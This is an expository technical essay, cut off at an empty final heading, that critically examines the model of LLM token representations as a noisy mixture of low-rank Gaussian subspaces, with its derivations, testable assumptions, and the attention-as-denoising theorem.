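# Modelling LLM token representations as noisy mixtures of low-rank subspaces

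## Token representations, subspaces and three meanings of the claim

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A common claim is that the points lie close to a number of subspaces, which are flat pieces of the space with far fewer dimensions. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turned this claim into a probability model, a mixture of low-rank Gaussians with noise. In this model, each token belongs to one subspace and lies near it, with its position following a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

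This model combines three claims: that subspaces exist, that each token belongs to one of them, and that the distribution within each is Gaussian. Evidence that subspaces exist does not show whether a token uses one or several, and neither fact determines the shape of the distribution. Membership is the least clear of the three, because researchers who write that token representations "lie near a union of subspaces" can mean at least three different things.

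### What a token representation is

A model begins with its embedding table, a fixed list with one vector per vocabulary item. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the table as a finite set of N points in d dimensions, where N is the vocabulary size and d is often 4,096. The vectors in the table don't depend on context, so the token "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

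Context enters through the layers. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, starts from the table entry, and in the simplest designs adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Each layer then makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network) transforms each token's vector on its own. In symbols, with $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector after layer $\ell$:

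$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{attn}} + \Delta_{\text{MLP}}$$

After attention, the token "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". The embedding table has only N entries, whereas these contextual vectors form a cloud with one point for each token in the text. *Less is More* (2025) points out that a token in context has a vector at every layer, so each layer has its own cloud. A claim about subspaces therefore has to specify the layer, and a finding about the embedding table does not automatically apply to the middle layers.

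In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Many researchers also call this vector an embedding. Elhage and colleagues dislike that name, partly because they believe the stream at one token often has subspaces dedicated to information about other tokens. "Token representation" means the value of the stream (or of a similar vector) for one token at one layer. "Hidden state" and "activation" are other names for the same thing.

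The architecture gives some reason to expect subspaces. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other, and what they write stays there until a later layer removes it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found a channel in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that is a subspace of only three dimensions. This doesn't establish how many subspaces a given token uses at once.

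### Subspaces, unions and nearness

A subspace is a flat set through the origin that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In three dimensions, the origin is the point (0, 0, 0), and subspaces include lines and planes through it, as well as the whole space. The dimension of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it. Shifting a subspace away from the origin gives an affine subspace. For example, lists of three probabilities that add up to one all lie on a plane that misses the origin, because three zeros do not add up to one.

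Rank applies the same idea to a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, by counting the independent directions among its columns. If a thousand vectors lie in one plane through the origin, the matrix with those vectors as columns has rank at most two. A low-rank Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud that spreads in only a few directions.

To project a vector onto a subspace is to find the nearest point in it, by dropping a perpendicular. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. The projection of $x$ is then $UU^{\top}x$, and Pythagoras's theorem splits the squared length of $x$ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside. The outside share measures how near the vector is:

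$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert x - UU^{\top}x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means that $x$ lies in the subspace, and 1 means that $x$ is perpendicular to it. The vector (3, 4, 1) has squared length 26, of which 1 comes from the component outside the floor plane, so its outside share is 1/26, or about 4%.

A measure of how close a vector lies to a subspace needs a chance baseline. In three dimensions, about one random direction in five has 4% or less of its squared length outside a given plane, so 4% is not especially small. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average 98.4% of its squared length outside a given 64-dimensional subspace, so a figure of 4% would be very unlikely by chance.

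How well a subspace appears to fit a dataset also depends on whether the vectors are measured from the origin or from their mean. Suppose a dataset contains only the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), in equal numbers. The line along the first axis leaves less than 1% of each vector's squared length outside it, but misses the only difference between the vectors. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by reporting the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error of a reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the dataset's mean. By this measure, the line leaves 100% of the variance unexplained.

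A union of subspaces is the set of points that lie in at least one of several subspaces. For example, take the floor and a vertical line through the origin. The points (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are both in the union, but their sum (3, 4, 5) is not, because half its squared length lies outside the floor and half outside the line. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, note for this reason that a union is not a subspace, and *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) makes the same point about adding two signals from a union. To measure how near a vector is to a union, one computes the share of its squared length outside each member and takes the smallest. Adding a member can lower that number but never raise it, so a union with very many members can be close to many vectors, including ones with no structure.

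### One family, three readings

The three meanings fit one formula. Suppose a layer has K blocks, each a small subspace with basis $B_k$, and build each token representation from $s$ of them:

$$x = \sum_{k \in S} B_k c_k + \text{noise}, \qquad |S| = s$$

Here $S$ is the set of blocks in use, which may differ from token to token, and $c_k$ holds the token's coordinates in block $k$. Eldar and Mishali studied such signals long before anyone applied the idea to language models. The readings differ in the value of $s$.

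For example, with three perpendicular axes in a room, a point must lie on one of the axes if $s = 1$ and on one of the three planes spanned by pairs of axes if $s = 2$. If $s = 3$, it can be anywhere.

The **mixture reading** sets $s = 1$, so each token representation lies near exactly one of K subspaces. The representation of "bank" in a sentence about loans might lie near a finance subspace, where its coordinates indicate what kind of financial thing it is. Silva, Chen and colleagues (2011) call this one-block sparsity in their signal processing paper *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces*. Each signal uses only one block, so the signals fall into non-overlapping clusters. They also connect block sparsity with the mixture of factor analyzers, a Gaussian mixture in which each component has its own centre and low-rank spread.

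In the **sparse-sum reading**, $s$ is larger than one but small compared with K. "Bank" gets contributions from finance, being a noun, the language of the text, and perhaps dozens of other features. The blocks are often single directions, and *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces* (2013) shows that ordinary sparsity is the special case of one-dimensional blocks. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the residual stream in this form, as a learned dictionary of directions times a sparse list of coefficients, plus noise.

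The **factored reading** sets $s = K$, with $K$ small and fixed. Every token has a component in every block, and each block holds a kind of information rather than a kind of token. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give the cleanest version. They trained a small transformer on data from five hidden processes running in parallel and tested whether it tracked each one in its own perpendicular subspace. Tracking a process takes three normalised numbers, only two of which can vary freely, so each process needs two dimensions. The five processes therefore need ten, and the trained network used about ten of its 120. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a similar division in a language model, where one subspace of an activation encodes roughly that the token is a first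 name and another encodes that it is exactly "John".

The factored reading confines the vector only if the factors' subspaces together span less than the whole space. In the experiment by Shai and colleagues they do, because ten dimensions are far fewer than 120, but all tokens share one ten-dimensional flat, with no choice between flats. By contrast, 32 perpendicular blocks of 128 dimensions fill a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Every vector, including random noise, is then an exact sum of 32 parts with an outside share of zero, so measuring distances cannot refute the reading. In that case the reading is informative only if something further can be shown, for instance that each block carries its own kind of information or that the blocks vary independently.

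### The hypotheses behind the sparse sum

Most of the research cited for subspaces in language models starts from two hypotheses about features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this is about dogs". One, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a model represents features as directions in its activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split this hypothesis into two claims, that every representation of a feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, instead separate linear storage, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear readout, where a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers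 a feature's value. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, an activation width of order $k \log(m/k)$ is enough for a nonlinear decoder, while a linear decoder needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a model has more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea at length and produces superposition in small artificial networks. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes interference. If three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and only one is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, but reading along each of the others gives −½. A decoder that sets negative values to zero removes this error completely. If two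 features are active at that strength, however, their readings fall to ½ each, and if all three are active, every reading is zero. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which is why the two hypotheses usually appear together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), builds this into its definition: features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still read each one back to a stated accuracy.

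Engels and colleagues reject the linear representation hypothesis's claim that every feature is one-dimensional. In their account, the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions. They therefore replace each direction with a small subspace, or block, nearly perpendicular to the others, and keep the sparse sum. This does not change $s$, and a token can still use many blocks at once.

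The usual tool for finding such a sum is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard recipe, which they applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a score for each dictionary entry $i$, then sets negative scores to zero:

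$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its score and adds the results to a fixed vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \lVert d_i \rVert$ small. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active entry in proportion to its strength, so the network learns to leave nearly all entries at zero. Nobody specifies the features in advance. The largest dictionary in the Claude experiment had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Other versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores, while the JumpReLU SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues learn a separate threshold for each entry and are trained with a penalty on the number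 of entries that exceed their thresholds.

An SAE approximates each activation by a point in the flat that its active directions span. The fixed vector $b$ shifts every flat away from the origin, so the flats are affine. Scores cannot be negative, so the approximation must lie within a wedge of the flat. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ could loosely be read as a mixture, with each token assigned to a single ray, but in practice researchers allow dozens of active directions or more.

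### Counting the flats

The readings differ clearly in how many subspaces they allow. If $K$ blocks are available and a token uses $s$ of them, there are $\binom{K}{s}$ possible combinations.

A mixture of twelve subspaces has twelve flats. If each token instead combines two of the twelve blocks, there are 66 flats. Combining six gives 924, and combining all twelve gives one. SAEs can have far more. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses dictionaries eight times as large as the model's width, with 64 entries active per token. For a model of width 2,048, that means 16,384 entries, which is also the smallest dictionary size in Gemma Scope. There are about 4 × 10^180 ways to choose 64 directions out of 16,384, and each choice spans its own 64-dimensional flat, as long as none of its directions is a linear combination of the others.

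| Reading | Blocks available | In use per token | Possible flats | Dimensions of each flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, twelve subspaces | 12 | 1 | 12 | those of one block |
| Sparse sum, typical SAE | 16,384 single directions | 64 | about 4 × 10^180 | 64 |
| Factored, as in Shai and colleagues | 5 blocks of 2 dimensions | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Identifying one of twelve flats takes less than four bits, whereas identifying one of 4 × 10^180 takes about 600. Under the sparse-sum reading, much of what a representation conveys can therefore lie in *which* directions are active, apart from their coefficients. The flats also overlap. Replacing one of a flat's 64 directions with another gives a new flat that shares 63 dimensions with the old one, and every flat has about a million such neighbours. Twelve well-separated subspaces would show up as twelve groups in the data, which a clustering program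 could find. With 10^180 flats, nobody could collect even one data point for each, and there is no reason to expect clean gaps between them.

Both pictures are, strictly speaking, unions of low-dimensional subspaces. Silva and colleagues make this point about sparse signals in general, then explain how much simpler the problem becomes when only one block is active. The shared vocabulary makes it easy to switch from one reading to the other, as Wang and colleagues do. They support their model by citing Templeton and colleagues, Engels and colleagues, and a paper by Luo and colleagues that uses a dictionary of concepts. All three works decompose a representation into a sum of several parts. Wang and colleagues conclude that token representations approximately lie in a union of low-dimensional subspaces, which is reasonable as a statement about sets. Their formal model then divides the tokens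 into K groups and gives each group a single subspace for its signal, with only weaker noise in the others.

They call the model idealized and concede that real representations have a more complicated structure. They also argue that it fits the superposition hypothesis, since each subspace basis can stand for a set of semantic features and each token is a sparse combination of them. The fit is loose, because a token in the model has a random coefficient on every basis vector of its own subspace and is sparse only in that it uses one subspace and none of the others. For their analysis they also assume that the subspaces are perpendicular, so the subspaces' dimensions cannot add up to more than the width of the stream, whereas superposition requires more features than dimensions.

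The step may still work as an approximation. Tokens might use many directions but only in a few recurring combinations, so that only a few dozen of the 10^180 possible flats matter. A mixture with modest K would then describe the data well. Testing this requires measuring which directions occur together in real models' activations, because counting the possible combinations can't settle it.

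## The noisy mixture of low-rank Gaussians

Wang and colleagues state their model, which they label Definition 1, as a recipe for generating token representations at random. It starts from N tokens, already sorted into K groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$ so that each token is in exactly one group. A token $i$ in group $k$ then gets the vector

$$z_i = U_k a_i + \sum_{j \neq k} U_j e_{i,j}, \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{p_k}), \quad e_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \delta^2 I_{p_j})$$

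The first term is the signal and the sum is the noise. The vector $z_i$ has $d$ coordinates. The $d \times p_k$ matrix $U_k$ has perpendicular unit vectors as columns, and these span the $k$-th subspace, which has dimension $p_k$. The vector $a_i$ holds the token's $p_k$ coordinates inside its own subspace. The notation $\mathcal{N}(0, I_{p_k})$ means that each of these coordinates is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vector $e_{i,j}$ holds the token's coordinates in another subspace $j$, which are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\delta$. All the draws are independent. When $\delta$ is below 1, each noise coordinate has a smaller spread than each signal coordinate.

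### The shape of one group

The covariance of a group describes how far its cloud of points spreads in each direction. Since every draw has mean zero, so does $z_i$, and the covariance is the average of $z_i z_i^\top$. Multiplying this out gives products of the signal with itself, of each noise term with itself, and of different terms with each other. The mixed products average to zero because the draws are independent. In the remaining products, $a_i a_i^\top$ averages to the identity matrix and $e_{i,j} e_{i,j}^\top$ to $\delta^2$ times the identity, which leaves

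$$\Sigma_k = U_k U_k^\top + \delta^2 \sum_{j \neq k} U_j U_j^\top$$

Wang and colleagues assume for their analysis that the subspaces are perpendicular. The variance is then 1 in every direction of the group's own subspace, $\delta^2$ in every direction of the others, and zero in any direction perpendicular to them all. "Low-rank" therefore describes only the signal, because noise spreads the cloud through all K subspaces. If their dimensions add up to $d$, the cloud fills the whole space.

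In that case we can also write the covariance as $(1-\delta^2)\,U_k U_k^\top + \delta^2 I$, which is the covariance of a slightly weaker signal plus isotropic noise (noise of equal strength in every direction).

### An example the size of GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 model has 768-dimensional token vectors and 12 attention heads per layer. Wang and colleagues pair each subspace with one head, which suggests K = 12 subspaces of p = 64 dimensions. Together these fill the space exactly. This example uses a noise level of $\delta = 0.2$, the lower of the two in their simulations.

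The energy of a vector is its squared length. The 64 signal coordinates each contribute 1 on average, so the expected signal energy is 64. Each noise coordinate contributes 0.04 on average, which adds up to 2.56 in each of the other subspaces and 28.16 across all eleven. On average, about 31% of a token's energy therefore lies outside its own subspace, compared with 92% for a random direction. The token is much closer to its subspace than a random vector would be, but not especially close.

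Pooling the groups hides this structure. If the 12 groups are of equal size, the variance of the whole dataset is (1 + 11 × 0.04)/12 = 0.12 in every direction, so principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, would find no preferred direction. A single round Gaussian cloud can have the same covariance. One way to produce such a cloud is to give every token independent Gaussian contributions of equal strength from all 12 subspaces. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing that kind of sum with a mixture in their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. The difference shows only in individual tokens. In the sum, each subspace holds about 7.68 units of a token's energy, whereas in the mixture one holds about 64 and the rest about 2.56 each.

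### Assigning a token to a subspace

Suppose someone knows the subspaces but not which group a token came from. Let $E_j = \lVert U_j^\top z \rVert^2$ be the token's energy in subspace $j$. A Gaussian density falls off with squared distance divided by variance, so under group $k$ the energy in subspace $k$ counts once and all other energy counts $1/\delta^2$ times:

$$\log p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(E_k + \tfrac{1}{\delta^2}\sum_{j \neq k} E_j\Big) + \text{constant}$$

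If all subspaces have the same dimension, the constant is the same for every group. Comparing groups $k$ and $j$, and assuming they are equally common, everything cancels except the two energies in question:

$$\log \frac{P(k \mid z)}{P(j \mid z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\delta^2} - 1\Big)\,(E_k - E_j)$$

When $\delta$ is below 1, the multiplier is positive, so the most probable group is the one whose subspace captures the most of the token's energy. If the subspaces had different dimensions, this comparison would need a correction, because a higher-dimensional subspace captures more energy by chance.

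In the example, the multiplier is 12 and the expected difference in energy is 61.44, so the typical log odds are about 737 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about 10^320 to 1. The table also includes the higher noise level that Wang and colleagues simulated.

| | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected energy in the token's own subspace | 64 | 64 |
| Expected energy in each other subspace | 2.56 | 16 |
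| Expected energy in all eleven others | 28.16 | 176 |
| Share of energy outside the token's own subspace | 31% | 73% |
| Typical log odds against one rival | 737 nats | 72 nats |
| Chance that some other subspace holds more energy | about 2 in 10^27 | about 1 in 2 million |

The model predicts near-certain membership even when nearly three quarters of a token's energy is noise. The noise is spread over eleven subspaces, so no single one is likely to receive enough to exceed the signal. The 64 dimensions also provide 64 independent pieces of evidence, each contributing about 11.5 nats at the lower noise level.

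The same arithmetic makes the rule a poor test of the model. If a token has 40 units of energy in one subspace and 35 in another, close to an even split, the formula at $\delta = 0.2$ still gives 60 nats in favour of the first, or odds of about 10^26 to 1. Confident assignments on real activations would therefore not show that each token uses one subspace. Testing that requires examining the energies themselves, particularly the second-largest.

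### From moving objects to tokens

The idea of sorting points by subspace comes from computer vision. In *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, first published in a journal in 2005, Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012) stated the problem in general form: given points from several subspaces, find the number of subspaces, their dimensions, a basis for each, and the group of each point. They called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because knowing the subspaces would make it easy to find the groups, and vice versa. Their algebraic method fits equations to all the points at once, then uses these equations to find the subspaces. For example, if the points come from a vertical line ($x_1 = x_2 = 0$) and the floor ($x_3 = 0$), they all satisfy $x_1x_3 = 0$ and $x_2x_3 = 0$. The method does not require the points to follow a Gaussian distribution.

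In computer vision, there were also good reasons to expect each point to lie in one subspace. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) cites the tracks of points on one rigidly moving object in a video, which lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and photographs of one face under changing light. A point on a moving car belongs only to that car, so its track lies in only one object's subspace. This argument doesn't apply to words, because a word can be a noun, a financial term and part of a French sentence all at once.

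Elhamifar and Vidal's survey of earlier methods shows that the Gaussian assumption was optional. Some statistical methods assumed Gaussian data inside each subspace, and another looked for the grouping that needs the shortest code when each group is a low-rank Gaussian. Other methods, including k-subspaces, did not assume Gaussian data. *Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2020) describes k-subspaces as minimising each point's distance to its subspace, which the method does by alternating between fitting subspaces and reassigning points. By Pythagoras's theorem, the subspace nearest a point is the one that holds the largest share of the point's energy, so this is the same assignment rule without probabilities.

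The mixture reached transformers through CRATE, a transformer-like network in which each layer carries out one step of an optimisation. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, designed it to push token representations towards a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians on low-dimensional subspaces. In the longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues call the mixture a "Low-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture Codebook" and write each token as

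$$z_i = U_{s_i}\alpha_i + \sigma w_i$$

where $s_i$ is the randomly chosen subspace, $\alpha_i$ holds Gaussian coordinates whose variances may differ, and $w_i$ is isotropic noise. The formula covers each token separately and leaves open how tokens depend on one another. The mixture was also a design goal, a distribution that a good network ought to produce, and not a finding about existing language models.

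*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the 2025 paper, used a related model, a mixture of low-rank Gaussians, to study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its general definition gives each group its own mean and covariance, and it sets the means to zero and the variances to one only for the theorems. The paper also generated images from the mixture, a single Gaussian and a trained network, starting from the same noise, and measured how far each model's images were from the network's. The mixture came closer than the single Gaussian on all four datasets. Its distance was 21% smaller for pictures of clothes but only 3% smaller for photographs of faces, so even for images the gain from having several subspaces depended heavily on the data.

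Definition 1 is stricter than these predecessors in some respects. It fixes all signal variances at one, makes the tokens independent and moves the noise into the other subspaces. The last change makes little difference in the GPT-2 example, where the subspaces fill the space and the result is the same as isotropic noise with a signal variance of 0.96. The larger change is in what the mixture describes. Wang and colleagues introduce it as a model of representations in trained language models, but their theorem about attention as denoising applies it to the initial representations, before the first layer. Buchanan and colleagues also restate the equation for initial representations, and describe the groups as "known subsets".

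### What would contradict the model

The definition and the later assumption that the subspaces are perpendicular amount to seven separate claims about the data. Each claim has consequences that can be checked against real activations. The middle column lists these consequences for the example with $\delta = 0.2$.

| Assumption | Prediction in the example | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
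| Single membership | The second-largest energy exceeds 5 in about 1 token in 10,000 | Many tokens with high energy in two or more subspaces |
| Zero mean | The average of 1,000 tokens from one group has a squared length of about 0.09 | A group average far from the origin |
| Equal variance within a subspace | Variance 1 in all 64 directions | A few directions that hold most of the variance |
| Gaussian coefficients | A signal coordinate is larger than 3 or smaller than −3 in 0.27% of tokens | Coordinates that are usually near zero and occasionally very large, or points on a ring |
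| Independent noise, only in the other subspaces | Variance 0.04 in each of the other 704 directions, unrelated to the signal | Coordinates in other subspaces that the signal helps to predict |
| Orthogonal subspaces | A direction in one subspace has no component in another | Subspaces that share directions or meet at small angles |
| Independent tokens | One token's coordinates carry no information about its neighbour's | Correlated coordinates in neighbouring tokens |

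Some of these assumptions are easier to give up than others. Groups can be centred away from the origin, as the mixture of factor analyzers allows. A group can also be low-rank without being Gaussian, like the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues describe, which fits well in a two-dimensional subspace. But if a token representation can belong to more than one group, the model is no longer a mixture.

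Definition 1 treats a token's energy outside its main subspace as random and uninformative, whereas the sparse-sum reading attributes it to the token's other features. The size of this energy alone doesn't show which description is right, because the model permits any $\delta$. If the token's coordinates outside its main subspace varied systematically with its grammar, language or topic, that would be evidence against the noise interpretation.

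Wang and colleagues say orthogonality is "not restrictive", because random low-dimensional subspaces in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. They add that their results extend to other subspaces with more work. The first argument is weak at GPT-2's size. If two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are chosen at random, a vector in one has on average 1/12 of its energy in the other. A signal with 64 units of energy would therefore leak about 5.3 units into each other subspace, twice as much as the noise. In a 4,096-dimensional space it would leak only 1 unit, so the argument is stronger for larger models if the subspaces stay small.

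The evidence is clearest against the assumption that tokens are independent. This assumption allows long runs of tokens from the same group, because the groups are fixed in advance, but it requires each token's coordinates to be drawn independently. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the tokens in a typical dataset are not independent samples from the mixture, and that a network should learn the dependence between them, such as which words occur together. The assumption clearly fails for the initial representations, where two occurrences of "bank" start from the same entry in the embedding table and differ at most by a position vector. Two independent draws from the example would differ by a vector with a squared length of about 184.

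Wang and colleagues call the model idealized. They also suggest that ordinary attention, which is more flexible than the version they derive from the model, may better suit the representations of the most advanced models.

Their remark that tokens are sparse combinations of semantic features also fits poorly with the symmetry of the equation. A Gaussian with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the columns of $U_k$ within their subspace therefore doesn't change the distribution of the data, so no amount of data could show which columns are the features. A sparse code, by contrast, singles out particular directions, because a rotation would generally turn a few non-zero coefficients into many. The remark therefore fits the sparse-sum reading better than it fits Definition 1.

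Buchanan and colleagues show how to turn the mixture model into a sparse dictionary model. They place all the bases side by side in one large dictionary and write each point in the mixture as the dictionary times a list of coefficients that is non-zero in only one block. Then they drop the block requirement and require only that few coefficients be non-zero. In the GPT-2 example, the sparse model allows a token with 64 non-zero coefficients to have all of them in one block, or five or six in each of the twelve blocks. Definition 1 allows only the first case.

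## Theory: attention as denoising towards subspaces

Definition 1 describes a cloud of points but doesn't explain why a transformer would produce one. Wang and colleagues propose that attention heads do so by pushing noisy tokens towards their subspaces. If ordinary transformers work this way, their later layers should contain something close to a mixture. Wang and colleagues support their proposal with an attention operator, a theorem about it and experiments with networks built from it.

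### The operator step by step

The operator has one head per subspace. Head $k$ updates token $i$ in four steps:

1. It projects every token onto subspace $k$, which gives the $p$ coordinates $U_k^\top z_j$.
2. It compares token $i$ with each token $j$ by the dot product of their projections.
3. A function $\varphi$ turns these N scores into weights $w^{(k)}_{ji}$. The usual choice is softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.
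4. It takes the weighted sum of the projected tokens and maps it back into the full space.

The layer adds up the results from all heads, multiplies them by a step size $\eta$ and adds them to the token:

$$z_i \;\leftarrow\; z_i + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k \sum_{j=1}^{N} w^{(k)}_{ji}\, U_k^\top z_j$$

The double sum is multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA), which Wang and colleagues took from CRATE.

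Ordinary multi-head attention follows the same steps with four matrices per head. The query and key matrices produce the scores, the value matrix determines what the head mixes, and the output matrix maps the result back to the token space. Multi-head attention becomes MSSA when the query, key and value matrices of head $k$ all equal $U_k$ and the output matrix is $U_1, \dots, U_K$ placed side by side. Transformers normally divide each score by the square root of the head's width, a step the formula leaves out.

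*Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out that using one matrix for queries and keys makes the scores symmetric, so token $i$ scores token $j$ the same as $j$ scores $i$. A token's score with itself also can't be negative. Such scores can't express direction, which heads need to retrieve information from particular earlier tokens.

### Two derivations from CRATE

Yu and colleagues reached the operator by two routes. The first starts from a single token $x = z + \sigma w$, with a signal $z$ from their mixture and isotropic noise $w$. The best guess at $z$, in the sense of least squared error, is its average given $x$. Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, expresses this average as $x + \sigma^2 \nabla \log q(x)$, where $q$ is the density of the noisy tokens. For small noise and suitably balanced groups, it becomes

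$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \approx \sum_k m_k\, U_k U_k^\top x, \qquad m_k = \frac{\exp(\lVert U_k^\top x\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(\lVert U_j^\top x\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)}$$

The weights $m_k$ are a soft version of the rule that assigns a token to the subspace with the most energy. In the GPT-2-sized example, almost all the weight would go to one subspace, and a single step would remove nearly all the noise.

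This softmax compares subspaces for one token, whereas the softmax in attention compares tokens within one subspace. Yu and colleagues note that for a single token, their operator differs from the ideal denoiser only in how it combines the heads. The denoising depends on this difference, although they call it minor. With only one token, every head gives that token a weight of 1, and if the subspaces fill the space, the projections add up to the original vector, including its noise.

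The second route handles many tokens together. It minimises a coding rate, which estimates how much information it takes to store the projected tokens to a precision $\epsilon$:

$$R^c(Z) = \tfrac12 \sum_k \log\det\!\big(I + \gamma\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}$$

The gradient contains a matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues replace it with a two-term approximation, then replace the matrix of similarities with its softmax. The resulting step shrinks every token slightly, then adds the attention output. The CRATE layer and the network of Wang and colleagues both leave out the shrinking.

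Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, showed that this omission reverses the effect. The coding rate is a sum of logarithms of eigenvalues, and near $\lambda = 1$

$$\log \lambda \approx (\lambda - 1) - \tfrac12(\lambda - 1)^2$$

The first term produces the shrinking, and the second produces the attention. Gradient descent on the second term alone increases the eigenvalues. In a test with 196 random tokens, six heads and 12 attention-only layers, the coding rate rose at every layer.

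Full CRATE networks behave differently. Yu and colleagues trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the coding rate after attention fell from layer to layer in most cases. Hu and colleagues trained versions on the smaller CIFAR image datasets and measured the whole objective, which also rewards sparsity and diversity. In untrained networks, the objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then worsened. Training made the objective worse at nearly every layer. They suggest that some of the compression comes from CRATE's replacement for the MLP, a step that sets negative values to zero and is absent from the attention-only network.

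### Theorem 1

Wang and colleagues measure progress with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Let $Z_k$ contain the tokens of group $k$, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ be the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(Z_k) = \frac{\lVert U_kU_k^\top Z_k\rVert_F}{\lVert (I - U_kU_k^\top) Z_k\rVert_F}$$

This is a ratio of lengths, so its square is the ratio of energies. In the GPT-2-sized example with $\delta = 0.2$, the initial SNR is about $\sqrt{64/28.16} = 1.51$.

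The theorem assumes tokens from Definition 1, perpendicular subspaces of equal dimension $p$, groups of equal size, and heads that already have the correct bases. The weighting function applies softmax and then a threshold $\tau$. A weight above $\tau$ becomes $\tau$, and all other weights become zero. The remaining conditions are that $p$ is at least of order $\log N$, that $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N / p}$, that N is large enough, and that

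$$\tfrac12 < \tau \le \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-9p/32}}$$

Then, with high probability, each layer multiplies the SNR of every group by the same factor:

$$\mathrm{SNR}\big(Z_k^{(\ell+1)}\big) = (1 + \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{SNR}\big(Z_k^{(\ell)}\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the factor is 1.45. Three layers would raise the SNR in the example from 1.51 to about 4.6 and lower the share of energy outside the token's own subspace from 31% to 4.5%.

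For $N = 1{,}024$ tokens and $p = 64$, the noise bound is about 0.33 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof uses a constant of 1/8, which lowers the bound to 0.04. For this many tokens, the proof also requires $p$ to be at least 845, which is more than the width of the smallest GPT-2. With 12 subspaces, a further condition requires about 17 million tokens. Constants in such proofs are often much stricter than necessary, so the result may well hold for smaller networks, but the proof doesn't guarantee it at GPT-2's size.

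### How the signal gains on the noise

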